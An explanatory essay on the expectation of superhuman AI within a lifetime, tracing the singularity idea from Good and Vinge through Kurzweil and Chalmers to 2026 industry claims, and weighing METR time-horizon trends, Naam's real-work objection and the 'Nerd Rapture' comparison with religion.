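# Superhuman AI within a lifetime: the singularity expectation and the case for scepticism

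## What is expected, and why is it called the Nerd Rapture?

The technological singularity, or "the singularity", is a supposed point at which machines more intelligent than humans change human affairs so much that nobody could have predicted the result beforehand. The word comes from mathematics and physics, where a singularity is a point where the equations stop giving usable answers, as at the centre of a black hole. Mathematicians, science-fiction writers and, lately, the heads of large technology companies have expected the technological singularity within the lifetime of people now living. Critics mockingly call this expectation the Nerd Rapture, after the Christian belief that God will take the faithful up to heaven.

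The deadline implied by "within a lifetime" depends on whose lifetime is meant. For someone aged forty in 2026 it is perhaps the late 2060s, and for a child born this year it may be after 2100. A forecast that would be rash for the earlier date can be rather cautious for the later one.

### The terms

Human-level AI can do nearly all intellectual work as well as people can. Forecasters define it differently, with some requiring it to handle every occupation and others requiring it to pass a fixed list of tests, so a predicted date means little without the definition used. Superhuman AI, also called superintelligence, far exceeds the best people in nearly all intellectual work. Chess programs have beaten the world's best players since the 1990s, but they are not considered superintelligent because their ability is limited to chess.

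Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better. Progress need not accelerate as a result, because if each gain is much harder to find than the last, better systems may only keep the pace steady. An intelligence explosion is the special case in which each gain comes faster than the one before, until some limit stops it.

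*Three types of intelligence explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, distinguishes the types by how much of the industry AI would have to take over. In a software explosion, better programs and training methods are enough by themselves. An AI-technology explosion also requires AI to improve chip design, and a full-stack explosion requires it to improve chip manufacturing as well. Forethought expects AI to automate the software work first. The software feedback loop also has the shortest delays, since a company can train a new model far sooner than it can build a chip factory. If software gains alone are too weak to sustain an explosion, one of the wider loops could still produce one, more slowly.

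The expectation contains four claims: that people can build superhuman AI, that they will do it soon, that AI will improve itself at an accelerating pace, and that the world will change quickly as a result. Plenty of people hold some of these and reject others. Someone may think that the brain is a physical machine, and so that engineers could in principle outdo it, but still expect this to take three hundred years. Jeff Hawkins, who designed the PalmPilot and later turned to brain research, has argued that self-improving computers would run into limits of size and speed, so we would reach the same place a bit sooner, without a singularity. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an intelligence explosion is very likely but predicts a slow takeoff. Max More, a transhumanist philosopher, doubts the last claim. He argues that even a superintelligence would have to work through slow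 human institutions to get anything physical done, which would keep most of the old rules in force for years. Someone could also expect upheaval without superhuman AI, because millions of cheap human-level AI workers would be enough to cause it.

### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

In a 1958 tribute to his late colleague John von Neumann, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation between them about the ever faster progress of technology. Ulam wrote that this progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as we know them could not continue. The remark does not mention thinking machines. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, quoted it as a forerunner of his own idea but conceded that von Neumann seemed to have ordinary progress in mind.

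The British mathematician I. J. Good brought machines into the idea in 1965, when he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design even better ones, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century.

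The argument is short, and most later versions elaborate on it. Its weak point is the word "unquestionably". A machine that can design a better successor might make one that is only slightly better, or take a long time to design it.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, used "singularity" in a magazine article in 1983, and his 1993 paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored gave the word its usual meaning. He argued that humans solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection because they can run "what if" in their heads instead of trying things out in the world over generations. Minds that ran such simulations at far higher speeds would surpass us roughly as much as we surpass other animals. Vinge thought these minds could come from computers that "wake up", large computer networks that wake up together with their users, interfaces so close that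 the human user counts as superhuman, or biological improvement of the brain. He thought the routes that amplify human intelligence might well be easier than pure AI.

Vinge also tried to define "superhuman". He called a human-equivalent mind running at a higher speed weakly superhuman. A strongly superhuman mind would differ in quality, and he doubted that running a dog's mind very fast for a thousand years would produce any human insight. He considered superhuman intellect the essence of the singularity. Without it, he thought, progress would bring only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

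Vinge wrote of the singularity, "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." He based this range on the steady growth of computer hardware. But some researchers at the time suspected that single neurons compute far more than was generally believed. If they were right, Vinge wrote, the machines of 1992 might have been ten orders of magnitude short of a brain, hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s, and there might never be a singularity.

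The inventor Ray Kurzweil took the idea to a mass readership in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He forecast human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity by 2045, and he repeated both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* in 2024. Kurzweil, too, thus treats a machine that matches people and a transformed world as separate events, sixteen years apart. He added to Good's account the expectation that humanity would transcend its biological bodies and brains and merge with computers through nanotechnology and brain-computer interfaces, as *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) recounts. The twentieth century ended without the machine Good had expected, and Vinge's range has four years left.

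### Accelerating change, event horizon, intelligence explosion

By the mid-2000s people were using the word "singularity" for several theories. Yudkowsky (2007), the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sorted them into schools and gave each a modest core claim and a bolder one.

Kurzweil's school is called Accelerating Change. It holds that advances in technology speed up further advances, so people who expect only as much change as they have seen in their own lives will expect too little. The strong version adds that change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so one can predict with fair precision when new technologies, including AI, will arrive.

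Vinge's version of the singularity is the Event Horizon, named after the boundary around a black hole past which an outside observer sees nothing. It holds that human brains have produced all progress so far, and that the future will differ in kind when something smarter takes over. In the strong version, that future is absolutely unpredictable, because you would have to be as smart as a superior mind to know what it would do. Yudkowsky gives the example of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, whose moves you could predict only if you played at its level. But the strong version goes too far, because a spectator who cannot guess one of Deep Blue's moves can still make a fair bet on who will win.

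Yudkowsky put Good and himself under Intelligence Explosion. Intelligence is the source of technology, so a technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. The strong claim compares this loop to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. The outcome depends on whether that average is above or below one. If it is 0.9, a first improvement leads to ten in total and the process dies out. If it is 1.1, the process keeps growing unless something stops it, and the fiftieth round alone produces more than a hundred improvements.

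Yudkowsky argued that the core claims support one another but the strong ones tend to contradict one another. For example, some people predict what 2099 will be like by extending Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. This contradicts the strong Event Horizon claim, which rules out such predictions. It also contradicts the strong Intelligence Explosion claim, because progress should outpace Moore's law once faster minds do the research. The Intelligence Explosion and Event Horizon claims also conflict with each other, since saying that AI will climb rapidly to superintelligence before it reaches physical limits is itself a prediction about what happens after smarter-than-human AI arrives.

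Yudkowsky favoured one of the schools, but the distinction between them does not depend on his preference. It is useful because evidence for one school need not be evidence for another. For example, Accelerating Change predicts a long, smooth trend in computing power, but such a trend is very little evidence about whether each self-improvement would enable further ones.

Yudkowsky was harsher about definitions that came without an argument. An old FAQ from the Extropians, a transhumanist group, had defined the singularity as the time when technological development is at its fastest, just before it slows down. He asked what made that moment interesting, apart from its definition.

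### The nickname

Yudkowsky also described a "dreaded fourth meaning", as explained by someone who has read a blog post about a newspaper article. This person says that some crazy nerds think an unspecified huge nerd thing is about to happen, and adds, "It's geek religion, man." The jibe was therefore already common enough to parody by 2007.

The nickname's usual source in print is Ken MacLeod's science-fiction novel *The Cassini Division* (1998), which has the phrase "the Rapture for nerds". Science-fiction readers and people on internet mailing lists may well have used it earlier. The variant with "geeks" was in use by 2008, when Richard Dooling published *Rapture for the Geeks*. In June that year, *IEEE Spectrum*, the magazine of a large engineers' association, ran a special report on the singularity. Cory Doctorow and Charles Stross called their 2012 comic novel *The Rapture of the Nerds*,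 and within a year or so bloggers were using "Nerd Rapture" as a synonym for the singularity.

The name "Nerd Rapture" likens nerds who expect the singularity to Christians who expect the Rapture. In the version that many American evangelicals hold, God will one day lift living believers bodily into heaven and leave everyone else to face a time of catastrophe. Believers always think the day is close, and preachers have set dates for it and then set new ones. The comparison suggests that belief in the singularity rests more on a wish to be rescued from death than on reasons, that its adherents expect it conveniently within their own lifetimes, and that they count themselves among the saved.

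Some critics make the comparison with religion seriously. Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* opens with two examples of smart people whose beliefs its writer finds preposterous: the geneticist Francis Collins, who believes that Jesus rose from the dead, and Yudkowsky. Even if the comparison is fair, the forecast could still be right, because people can hold a true belief for religious reasons.

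### The claims of 2026 that it has begun

In January 2026 Elon Musk posted on X that "we have entered the singularity". Other leaders in the technology industry then made similar claims, but they did not mean the same thing by "singularity".

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said on a podcast in July, "We're now, like, in the singularity." News reports explained his remark in at least three ways. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) reported it as a claim that AI had crossed the threshold at which it can improve itself. Știrile ProTV's *Sam Altman, CEO OpenAI*, a Romanian report, defined the singularity as the moment when AI overtakes human intelligence and starts to develop at a pace that people can hardly anticipate or control. The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism* reported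 that he was announcing an era of superintelligence. The first claim could be true even if the other two were false. Altman added that AI had been moving along an exponential curve with no single tipping point, which puts him nearest to the Accelerating Change view.

In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Sam Altman wrote that "we are past the event horizon". The term is associated with Vernor Vinge's school, which holds that the future beyond the singularity cannot be predicted. Altman, however, went on to predict AI systems with novel scientific insights by 2026 and robots doing physical work in the real world by 2027.

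The fullest case came from Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, speaking to economists and officials at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok on 17 October. Clark (2026), in *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun*, defines the singularity as AI drastically raising the pace of science and technology as a whole, until humans struggle to keep up. As evidence, he cited achievements from 2026: AI systems had proposed solutions to long-standing mathematical problems, researchers had used AI to design viruses from scratch, and AI systems were increasingly able to run laboratory equipment remotely. He called these the first signs that AI "may be capable" of doing science at the frontier. This claim is weaker than his title, because his definition requires a faster pace across science, which he expected in "the coming years". He acknowledged being both a narrator of events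 in AI and an agent behind them.

Patrick and John Collison, the brothers who founded the payments company Stripe, say the singularity began on 1 January. Patrick Collison opened a conference on 29 April by calling it "day 119 of the singularity", according to The Blaze's *This company just bet billions on the singularity happening this year* (2026). In August the brothers repeated the claim in a letter to investors, which Primack and Lawler (2026) made public in *Stripe says "the singularity" has begun*. The Collisons used the word to mean a major inflection point in long-term trends, and admitted that it was "fuzzy and perhaps overworked". The trend they singled out was a sharp rise in the rate at which people start new firms, according to Free Press Journal's *Stripe Tells Investors The Singularity Began On January 1*.

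Kahn reports figures from Stripe showing that incorporations through its service for new companies more than doubled, that sign-ups rose 50% in a year, and that the median new customer of 2026 was earning 50% more than the median new customer of 2025 had at the same stage. A separate analysis of US Census data found 20% more one-person firms since 2025 and hardly any growth in larger ones, which fits the idea that AI tools let one person do the work of several. All of this could be true and important even if nobody ever builds a superhuman machine. The claim also comes from a company with a large financial interest in AI. Of the firms on Forbes' list of fifty leading AI companies, 88% use Stripe, and on the day of the letter Stripe confirmed that it was buying an AI business, reportedly for about $8 billion.

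Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more reserved, saying humanity was "in the foothills of the singularity". Știrile ProTV reports that he used the phrase in May, and also cites his estimate that AI could have a hundred times the impact of the Industrial Revolution.

None of the speakers claims in these quotations that a machine now far exceeds the best people in nearly all intellectual work. In his 2025 essay, Altman wrote only that humanity was "close to building" one. By Vinge's standard, they describe a glut of technical riches so far, with the essential ingredient yet to come. The statements are some evidence that well-placed people see AI progress speeding up, but they deserve less weight because those people have something to sell. They cannot settle whether the singularity has begun, because the speakers have not agreed on what would count.

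### Expectation, dismissal and the ground between

People respond to the prospect of superhuman AI in three main ways. One is confident expectation, as in Good's "unquestionably", Kurzweil's two dates and Clark's lecture. People who hold this view may be hopeful or terrified, but they agree that superhuman AI is coming.

Some people dismiss the singularity as not worth forecasting, and the nickname "Nerd Rapture" is dismissive in the same way. In 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, dismissed talk of a singularity and of conscious AI as speculation and invention. Hardly anyone has earned more from the AI boom than Huang, so a commercial interest in AI is an imperfect guide to which side someone takes.

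The intermediate position is that superhuman AI within a lifetime is neither certain nor impossible, and that the probability assigned to it should change with the evidence. Vinge, though confident, showed how to do this by writing down what he would expect to see if he was wrong. Anyone who takes this position has to give each of the four claims its own probability, rather than give a single one to "the singularity". The four claims together can't be more likely than the least likely of them, and a person who thinks superhuman AI quite probable by 2070 may still think an overnight transformation of the world very improbable.

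## Why do informed people expect superhuman AI within a lifetime?

In November 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project and led the writing of its scenario *AI 2027*, said the intelligence explosion seemed to be coming in 2027 "after all". Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, said that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reported both remarks, but added that most people in their small circle still think the extreme dangers are a few years off and that many of their premises remain hotly contested.

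The expectation starts from an old argument that superhuman AI is possible and would follow fairly soon after human-level AI. That argument doesn't include a date, so forecasters estimate one by extending trends. They once used the growth of computing power, and now mostly use the growth in the length of tasks that AI systems can complete.

### Good's argument and the step he left out

I. J. Good made the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Set out in numbered steps, it runs:

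1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than any person can.
4. People designed the first ultraintelligent machine, so it is one of the machines that people can design.
5. So it can design a machine better than itself, and that machine can do the same in turn.

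Good did not state the fourth step, which the philosopher David Chalmers supplied in *The Singularity* (2010). Without it, the argument has a gap, because a machine that designs better than people do might still be unable to design a machine better than itself. The same reasoning then applies to each new machine in turn. But a series of ever smaller improvements would satisfy every premise and still level off a little above the human level.

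Good also believed that people would need to understand more about the brain or thought before they could design such a machine. Developers have largely skipped that stage by training neural networks on enormous amounts of data, and they understand rather little about the resulting networks. Our ignorance of the brain is therefore a much weaker reason to expect a long wait than it seemed in 1965.

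### Chalmers's version

Chalmers uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. Superhuman AI falls somewhere between AI+ and AI++. His argument has three premises, and each holds only if no "defeater", such as a war or a ban, gets in the way:

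1. People will build AI before long.
2. Once they have it, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. AI+ will lead to AI++, again soon after.

Chalmers offers two arguments that there will be AI, one from the brain and one from evolution. The brain appears to be a machine whose parts obey physical laws. People will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and such a simulation would be an AI. J. R. Lucas, Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose all argued that no ordinary computer program can do what a human mind does. Chalmers replies that an AI need not be an ordinary computer program. If the brain uses some unusual physical process, engineers could build a machine that uses it too. John Searle and Ned Block objected that a perfect simulation might have no mind, but Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour here, and a machine with no inner life could still be better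 than us at inventing things. The objection he takes most seriously is that something non-physical steers the brain and nobody can copy it. He sees little evidence for this but does not regard the matter as settled.

The argument from evolution is that a blind process produced human intelligence, so designers with foresight should be able to do it much faster. One objection is that evolution may have been extraordinarily lucky. This is harder to dismiss than it sounds, because we would be here to discuss the question however unlikely it was for intelligence to evolve.

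The step from AI to AI+ depends on whether the method that produces AI is what Chalmers calls extendible, meaning that people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but nobody knows how to make it reliably produce geniuses. A perfect copy of a brain would likewise be no cleverer than the original. Machine learning looks extendible, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Since companies now build AI with machine learning, this premise is better supported than it was in 2010.

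### The proportionality thesis

The step from AI+ to AI++ rests on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, the claim that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If each generation of machines is 10% more intelligent than its designer, and AI++ means 100 times human intelligence, then reaching AI++ takes 49 generations, since 1.1<sup>*n*</sup> first exceeds 100 at *n* = 49. If instead each gain is half the one before, so that a 10% improvement leads to one of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21%, and the process never gets near AI++.

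Chalmers thinks diminishing returns of this kind may be the most serious structural obstacle to an explosion. He replies that the difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person is small on any scale that includes mice, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designs nothing of importance. The comparison is suggestive but loose, because Turing had predecessors and colleagues, and many people about as clever as he was invented nothing. For AI research, forecasters ask how many times software capability doubles when cumulative research input doubles, a number they call the returns to research.

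Chalmers notes that even with diminishing returns, a modest gain in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed would have some of the same effects. He recounts an argument about speed alone that goes back to the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff. Suppose computers double in speed every two years of research work, and computers then take over the research. The next doubling takes two years, the one after it takes one year, then six months, then three, and the infinite series adds up to four years. Physical limits would stop the doubling well short of infinity, but Chalmers sees little reason to think human brains are close to those limits.

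Chalmers shows that his argument works even if intelligence is not a single quantity. It is enough that some ability, such as programming, can be used to improve itself, and that other abilities people care about improve along with it. Whether they would is an open question. Machines could become astonishing programmers without becoming much wiser or much better at making peace, a possibility Chalmers calls a correlation obstacle.

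### Defeaters, and what "before long" means

Chalmers uses "defeater" to mean anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Some defeaters are circumstances, such as a nuclear war, an accident with a new technology, or a shortage of energy or money. Others are motivational. People may lose interest in building AI+, governments may ban it, or AI+ systems may themselves decline to build successors. Chalmers considers motivational defeaters the most likely to prevent an intelligence explosion. When he raised the idea of a ban with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the United States would not impose one, because another power would then probably build AI+ first.

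A similar discussion has since become public. In 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a voluntary worldwide slowdown in developing the most advanced models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia and President Trump disagreed. A forecast that leaves out such decisions describes only what people could build, and they may decide not to build it.

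Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so AI++ could arrive in 2300 and his argument would still have been right. He chose centuries to keep the conclusion conservative. As a result, someone can accept all three premises without expecting to live to see any of the predicted developments.

Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, but he put the chance of it before 2100 at over one half. He offered this as a personal estimate, and it does not follow from his premises.

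### The computing power of a brain

For decades, people usually predicted when human-level AI would arrive by estimating how much computing the brain does and working out when computers would match it. The roboticist Hans Moravec scaled up from the retina, a patch of nervous tissue whose work computer-vision programs could partly reproduce. Ray Kurzweil made the comparison famous. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) summarises the estimates made by then. Researchers had counted neurons and synapses, extrapolated from simulations of tiny pieces of brain, and compared speech-recognition programs with the part of the brain that handles hearing. Their estimates were consistently between 10^15 and 10^16 operations a second. Computing power was doubling every eighteen months, and on that trend a single computer would match a brain in twenty to thirty years, between 2032 and 2042. Optimists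 believed that the software would follow soon after.

This argument is attractive because it tolerates large errors. If the brain does ten times as much computing as the estimate, computers need 3.3 more doublings, which delays the date by only five years. If it does a thousand times as much, the delay is fifteen years.

This argument requires the doubling to continue, but no single technology improves exponentially for ever. Kurzweil's answer was his Law of Accelerating Returns. As Fisher and Severini (2025) explain in *Making AI Inevitable*, the law holds that each technology follows an S-curve, growing slowly, then quickly, then levelling off. Each technology also builds on earlier ones and has a steeper curve than they did, so technology as a whole keeps growing exponentially. This fairly describes past cases in which a successor arrived in time, but it does not guarantee that the next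 one will. Hutter also relays a warning from the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber that curves like Kurzweil's depend on which events one chooses to plot.

The weaker assumption is that hardware holds AI back. Chalmers rejected it because he thought the main bottleneck was software, and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. The largest supercomputers passed 10^16 operations a second at about the time Hutter was writing, and nobody had a human-level program to run on them. But hardware has mattered more than Chalmers allowed, because the neural networks behind today's AI are an old idea that began to work well only when people could train them with vastly more computing power. The comparison with the brain helps to estimate roughly when hardware stops being the limit. It is little help in predicting when the software will arrive, and in the last few years forecasters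 have preferred to measure what the software can do.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Most AI tests are useless for tracking long-term trends, because models soon reach the top score and researchers have to write a harder test with a different scale. METR addressed this by putting tasks of very different difficulty on one scale, the time a skilled person needs to complete them. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes how METR combined three sets of tasks for its original study. The set with the shortest tasks consisted of 66 single steps in software work that take a person between one and thirty seconds. The set with the longest consisted of research problems on which most experts make progress when given a full eight hours.

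METR pays skilled people to attempt the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, and *b* describes how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives one half. The horizon for 80% success is always shorter than the 50% horizon. It is a quarter as long if *b* is 1 and a sixteenth as long if *b* is 0.5.

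A twelve-hour horizon means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks of this kind that take a person twelve hours. It does not mean that the model works for twelve hours or can do everything a person does in that time.

GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, had a horizon of about 30 seconds, and GPT-4, released in March 2023, had one of about 4 minutes, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. Claude Opus 4.5 reached about five hours in late 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, reached about twelve. At the stricter 80% standard, Claude Mythos Preview reached four hours in early 2026.

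These gains have surprised even forecasters who expected a lot. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) says she predicted in January that the best model at the end of the year would have a 50% horizon of 24 hours, with a pessimistic value of 15 hours and an optimistic value of 40. By early March she thought this much too conservative. But she does not take the twelve-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 literally, because METR has few very long tasks and has only guessed how long a person would need for many of them. The estimate's 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours.

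METR has tried to improve the measure as models become too capable for it. In January METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks, and most of the new values fell within the error margins of the old ones. On 20 November it published a further update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added tasks far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring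 philosophical arguments.

This is the kind of gap Chalmers meant by correlation obstacles. Companies train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for success. This works well for code and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but is much harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a research direction, where success is vague or takes years to show. If judgement keeps lagging, research will still need people, and extrapolating from coding tasks will predict superhuman AI too early. But judgement may just improve later, since models also failed at nearly all long coding tasks a few years ago.

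### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research institute Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into a single number for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch designed the scale so that exponential growth in capability appears as a steady rise in points. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, states that the most advanced models have gained 14 points a year since late 2024 according to Epoch, and 16.4 points a year since August 2025 according to OpenAI, which uses its own internal version of the index.

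As a rule of thumb, about five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon among the models METR has tested. At 14 points a year the horizon would double every 4.3 months, and at 16.4 points every 3.7 months. Both are close to the four months that Newsroom America gives as METR's doubling time. This agreement is reassuring but only partly independent, because the conversion comes from METR's own results. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic's version of the index has lately risen about twice as fast as before, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

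### When would AI complete a one-year task?

The trend can be extended from the twelve-hour horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 to a task that takes a skilled person a working year of 2,000 hours. The horizon would have to grow by a factor of 167, which is 7.4 doublings. Horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and have doubled roughly every four months in more recent models. The table also shows the results for starting values at either end of METR's confidence interval.

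| Horizon in February 2026 | Doublings to 2,000 hours | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 hours | 8.6 | December 2028 | February 2031 |
| 12 hours | 7.4 | July 2028 | May 2030 |
| 66 hours | 4.9 | September 2027 | December 2028 |

From the central estimate, the two doubling times give dates 22 months apart. With uncertainty in the starting value included, the dates range from September 2027 to February 2031. That difference matters to a company making plans, but hardly matters over a lifetime. If the trend holds at either rate, AI will complete year-long software tasks about half the time by the early 2030s. This is the strongest reason to expect superhuman AI soon, and it explains why people who follow these charts closely are so alarmed.

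But completing such tasks half the time is not superhuman ability. To predict superhuman AI from these results, one must also assume that systems with very long horizons could take over AI research and that this research would then produce far better systems. Second Thoughts complained in 2025 that readers were treating METR's study as proof that AI would replace most workers within five years, which METR had not claimed.

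Doublings of the time horizon also may not all represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without METR's assumption that difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. He found that tasks that take people two minutes are barely easier for AI than tasks that take thirty. A model could therefore go from 3 minutes to 30 with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Part of the growth after GPT-4, which had a horizon of 4 minutes, thus required relatively little improvement. For longer tasks, the relationship Fithian estimated is close to a straight line, so his finding does not discredit the more recent jump from five hours to twelve.

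The tasks themselves are a bigger problem. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace most knowledge workers. He cites METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from ordinary work. A computer scores every task, which leaves little room for judgement. The model never has to coordinate or compete with anyone and rarely has to economise on a limited resource, and a mistake rarely has severe consequences. Witkin adds that METR based its human completion times on a very small, unrepresentative group.

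Horizons vary widely between kinds of work. In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) reports that horizons in mathematics are fairly similar to those in software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by looking at the screen. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in a real kitchen was about two minutes. A factor of 100 is 6.6 doublings, so screen-based work is two to four years behind software if it improves at the same rate, but nobody has shown that every kind of work does.

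### Naam's objection from real work

Until September 2026, critics could say that METR's tasks were unrealistic, but they had few figures on real work to compare them with. Then OpenAI published data on how often its agents succeed at tasks its researchers actually give them. Google DeepMind followed with a similar chart, and OpenAI released a longer series in November. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technologist and author Ramez Naam used these data to argue that the famous charts badly mislead people about both how capable AI is now and how fast it is improving. In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, the columnist Richard Hanania used one of Naam's charts to answer a critic who had cited METR's horizons and Epoch's index as evidence for very short timelines.

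Naam estimates that the horizon on real work at 80% success is about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He raised the OpenAI figure above what the company's own data show to allow for failures caused by vague requests or broken tools. Horizons inferred from Epoch's index and METR's tasks are 33 times longer than OpenAI's and 41 times longer than Google's. The original *AI 2027* scenario projected that AI would by now complete tasks of several months on a METR-style scale, and Naam finds that it overestimates real horizons by more than a hundredfold.

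Part of this gap was already known. METR times programmers with general skills, and an expert who already knows the particular software may be up to ten times faster. Accounting for that difference still leaves a gap of three or four times. Naam acknowledges that METR understood the problem and has been working on it, and that Kokotajlo and his co-authors had warned that real-world horizons might be much shorter than those on tests.

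A fixed gap would only postpone the dates. Even a factor of 100 is less than seven doublings, or a little over two years at the recent pace. So Naam's more damaging argument is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than either METR's trend or *AI 2027* implied.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides a rough check on this, since it gives success rates for two lengths of task in March and October. The last two rows of the table come from fitting METR's curve to those rates, with each group of tasks placed at the geometric midpoint of its range.

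| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The horizon on real work at 50% success doubled about every five months, which is between the two rates used above. At 80% success, it would take about nineteen months to double. So the trend and Naam's objection can both be right, because OpenAI's agents have become much better at long tasks while remaining nearly as unreliable as before on short ones.

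The calculation is crude. Two success rates determine the curve exactly, leaving no data to test it, and the 80% horizons are well outside the range of the data. OpenAI also warns that its staff may give the models different tasks as they improve. If those tasks are harder, the figures understate progress. Success rates also vary by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

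Which success rate matters depends on whether someone checks the work. An agent that succeeds half the time is very useful to a researcher who can quickly spot a failure and try again. An agent that has to complete ten tasks in a row unchecked, with an 80% chance of success on each, gets through all ten about 11% of the time. Fully automated AI research would be more like the unchecked case, at least wherever the agents could not reliably catch their own mistakes. Naam's slower figure is therefore more relevant to the most dramatic forecasts.

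It does not make superhuman AI remote, though. The horizon must double 12.9 times to grow from 16 minutes in October 2026 to one working year. If it doubles every four months, AI would complete year-long tasks with 80% reliability in early 2031. If it doubles every seven months, AI would do so in the spring of 2034. If it doubles every nineteen months, that would take about twenty years, when someone who is forty now would be about sixty.

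## Is the expectation a religious hope in technical form?

I. J. Good, Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil expected superhuman machines long before METR measured its first time horizon, so METR's trend can't have convinced them. Critics suspect that a religious kind of longing did. If such longing also convinced many of today's believers, they would expect the singularity whatever the charts looked like, and their confidence would be very little evidence about whether it is coming.

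### The comparison

Millenarian movements expect a perfect world to replace the present one soon and completely. According to the Social Science Research Council, the usual story begins when people who are already deeply dissatisfied with the world hear a prophecy that warns of a great event and calls on them to prepare. The prophecy then starts to come true with a time of tribulation.

The science journalist John Horgan thinks the singularity fits this pattern. He was the token sceptic at the 2008 Singularity Summit, where he debated Kurzweil before hundreds of people he calls true believers. In *The Singularity Cult*, Horgan (2025) writes that singularitarians are too smart to worship God, so they worship technology and expect it to let them live for ever. He and other critics compare the singularity to religion on four main points.

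One parallel with religious hope is the belief that a break in history is close. Vinge wrote in 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. Other versions are less imminent or less abrupt. David Chalmers allowed centuries for the conclusion of his argument to come true, and Sam Altman expects a "gentle" singularity.

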